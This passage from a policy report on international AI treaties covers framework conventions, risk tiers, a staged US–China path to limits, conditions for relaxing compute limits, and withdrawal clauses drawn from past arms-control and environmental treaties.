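Downs and colleagues also suggest that deeper agreements may need fewer members, since a group can leave out states that would often break the rules. They do not know how often governments have to choose between a deeper agreement and a larger membership. Their suggestion is a reason to start an AI agreement with a few capable states and add others later.

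### Would a framework convention work for AI?

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes following the model of the ozone treaties. States would first agree on broad aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about the technology. They would then negotiate separate protocols, and could sign some before the others were ready. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI, concentration of power, military uses and the possibility of sentient AI.

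A protocol on public safety would come early because the harm could be extreme and might arrive soon, and because all countries want to avoid it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
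| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safety measures exist |

The rules could then tighten or loosen without a new treaty. A type of system could move down a tier if researchers found a reliable way to control it, or up if they discovered new dangers. A scientific commission would assess the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power as a possible guide, since regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 per year. But engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable figures for loss of control over AI. Where scientists disagree, the paper recommends relying on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. This rule is sensible for an irreversible danger, but it would cause disputes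 over which estimates were reasonable, because a single pessimistic one could move a company's best model into the prohibited tier.

A framework convention can also let states postpone difficult decisions. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) therefore favours a hybrid that combines a broad scope with specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas would also list the planned protocols in the convention and set dates for negotiating them. Dates help but do not force states to agree, so signing the safety protocol on the same day as the convention would be safer than promising to negotiate it afterwards.

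### From joint statements to verified limits

Even the draft halt agreement comes with a gradual path, which Scher and colleagues describe in six stages as one possible route rather than a recommendation. The table compares these stages with the situation in December 2026.

| Stage | What would happen | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and Chinese leaders renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | A 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but no pledge on cyberattacks |
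| 2 | The two countries open secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and announce large training runs in advance | A promised channel for AI incidents |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them | Not started |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect and other countries join | Not started |
| 5 | Researchers work on making superintelligence safe while governments prepare for its effects | Depends on stage 4 |
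| 6 | Developers build superintelligence using the solutions found | Depends on stage 5 |

The early stages are useful in themselves, and inspectors would learn from the exchanged information what to look for later. Downs and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to the move from the second stage to the third. Before then, neither country has to give up anything valuable, so an easy start is not evidence that the next step will be easy.

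The stages have no dates. The ozone treaties, one of the faster examples, took 45 months to get from the signing of the Vienna Convention to binding limits in force. The climate treaties took almost 13 years to reach the same point. At recent rates of progress, the tasks that AI agents can complete would become between 86 and 2,400 times longer in 45 months, and the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a sixtieth or less. These trends may not last, but negotiators who expect them to continue cannot plan on as slow a timetable as the ozone treaties had.

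Governments can sometimes move much faster. MIRI suggests a frightening near miss or a surge of public support could create political will that does not exist today. If so, work on the early stages would still be worthwhile, because leaders in a crisis could adopt limits that officials had already drafted and methods that inspectors had already tested. But this would help only if people could survive the crisis and recover from it.

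The Vienna Convention began with research and left restrictions for later. Because AI is developing so quickly, Finke suggests that an agreement could instead impose restrictions immediately and decide later when to relax them. Governments would be accepting the burden of restrictions before they fully understood the danger, so they would want to know how the restrictions could end.

### When could the limits be relaxed?

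Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for success that would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal is achieved. Leaving out such criteria makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but most proposals to limit AI are meant to be temporary.

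A relaxation condition is a term in an agreement that loosens its limits once met, for example by raising the amount of compute that developers may use for training. Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, tentatively ranking accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy is whether the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or someone else tries to keep the limits in place. Sovereignty is how much control states keep over their own decisions, including whether they have a realistic way out of the agreement. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and precedent is whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

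| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
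| Conditions to be specified later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

If a treaty has no clause on ending or withdrawal, international law generally lets it end only if all the parties agree. One state could then block any change, so the limits might remain long after the danger had passed.

A fixed end date is simple, but it would lift the limits whether or not the risk had fallen. Developers who expected the limits to expire could stockpile chips and prepare a large training run for the day after.

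A period without serious incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the agreement would have kept the most dangerous systems from existing. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. The high score for verifiability seems generous, since people often disagree about whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer.

A single global project would remove much of the pressure to race, but somebody would still have to decide when it could safely continue. If the condition for continuing required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

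Progress in preparedness comes closest to the purpose of the limits. It includes research on controlling AI as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The parties could appoint a council of experts and ask it whether lifting the limits would noticeably raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments might reject the answer if they worried about other risks or were willing to take more of a chance. The parties could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a useful AI system will stay within set bounds, or can fully explain its outputs.

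Practical tests can also be unreliable. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been too early, and withdrawing a model that people had already copied would be very difficult.

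A treaty that restricted only systems with specified dangerous abilities would already allow everything else, so Finke thinks it might need no relaxation condition, but recognises that nobody yet has a measure of capability that developers could not manipulate. Limits on compute do need a way to loosen, because compute is only a rough measure of danger.

### Five years or no end date?

Finke recommends that the agreement initially last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, but that some countries with weaker AI industries have not.

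This gives researchers time to learn how the limits work before anyone has to define safety. But a state that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests the parties could let a smaller group approve the next phase, which would help only if the most powerful members were willing to be outvoted.

The draft halt agreement has the opposite default. It lasts indefinitely, and the United States and China must both agree to any amendment, so the limits would stay if they disagreed about whether AI had become safe. Amendments would bind every other party, although the others could only recommend them. All parties would attend a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

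The better default depends on which mistake is worse. Keeping the limits too long would delay useful AI, whereas ending them too early could be irreversible. Anyone who shares Scher and colleagues' view of the danger should therefore prefer their default. But less worried governments may sign only if the agreement has an end date, in which case a five-year agreement would achieve more than a permanent one.

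A fixed compute limit would also become less strict as training methods improved, so an agreement needs a quick way to tighten its thresholds just to keep the restrictions as strict as before.

### How easy should it be to leave?

Most of the treaties Finke reviewed let a state withdraw after giving notice, but the terms vary.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Who has used the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
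| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after an initial four | Nobody |
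| START I (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |

Under the NPT, a state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months before leaving, which gives the Council time to respond.

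North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed how little a notice period can achieve. In 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection because it suspected undeclared plutonium production. North Korea gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said that only one more day had to pass. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and some still consider North Korea bound by the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme only after it tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement could prevent withdrawal at one day's notice by stating that a suspended notice must start again from the beginning, but it would be harder to make other governments use the notice period to respond.

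Finke recommends four months for a different reason. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up with the leading members and start building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume its own development at about the time the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

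The draft halt agreement requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, mainly to protect the countries that stay. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. It could still face enforcement after leaving if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

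Without such terms, a longer notice period would mostly delay the problem. A state that kept 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within about a month of leaving. But either superpower seems unlikely to dismantle its data centres to satisfy an agreement it had just decided to leave. Terms that made leaving harder would also make governments more wary of joining, even as they reassured the other members.

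Negotiators could let a state leave quickly if an outsider was catching up or another party had seriously broken the rules, and require a year's notice and the removal of chips in all other cases. A departing state would claim the quick exit, so the agreement would have to name someone to decide whether it qualified. Otherwise, a state could stop obeying the rules and the parties could still be arguing long afterwards about whether it had left, as has happened with North Korea.
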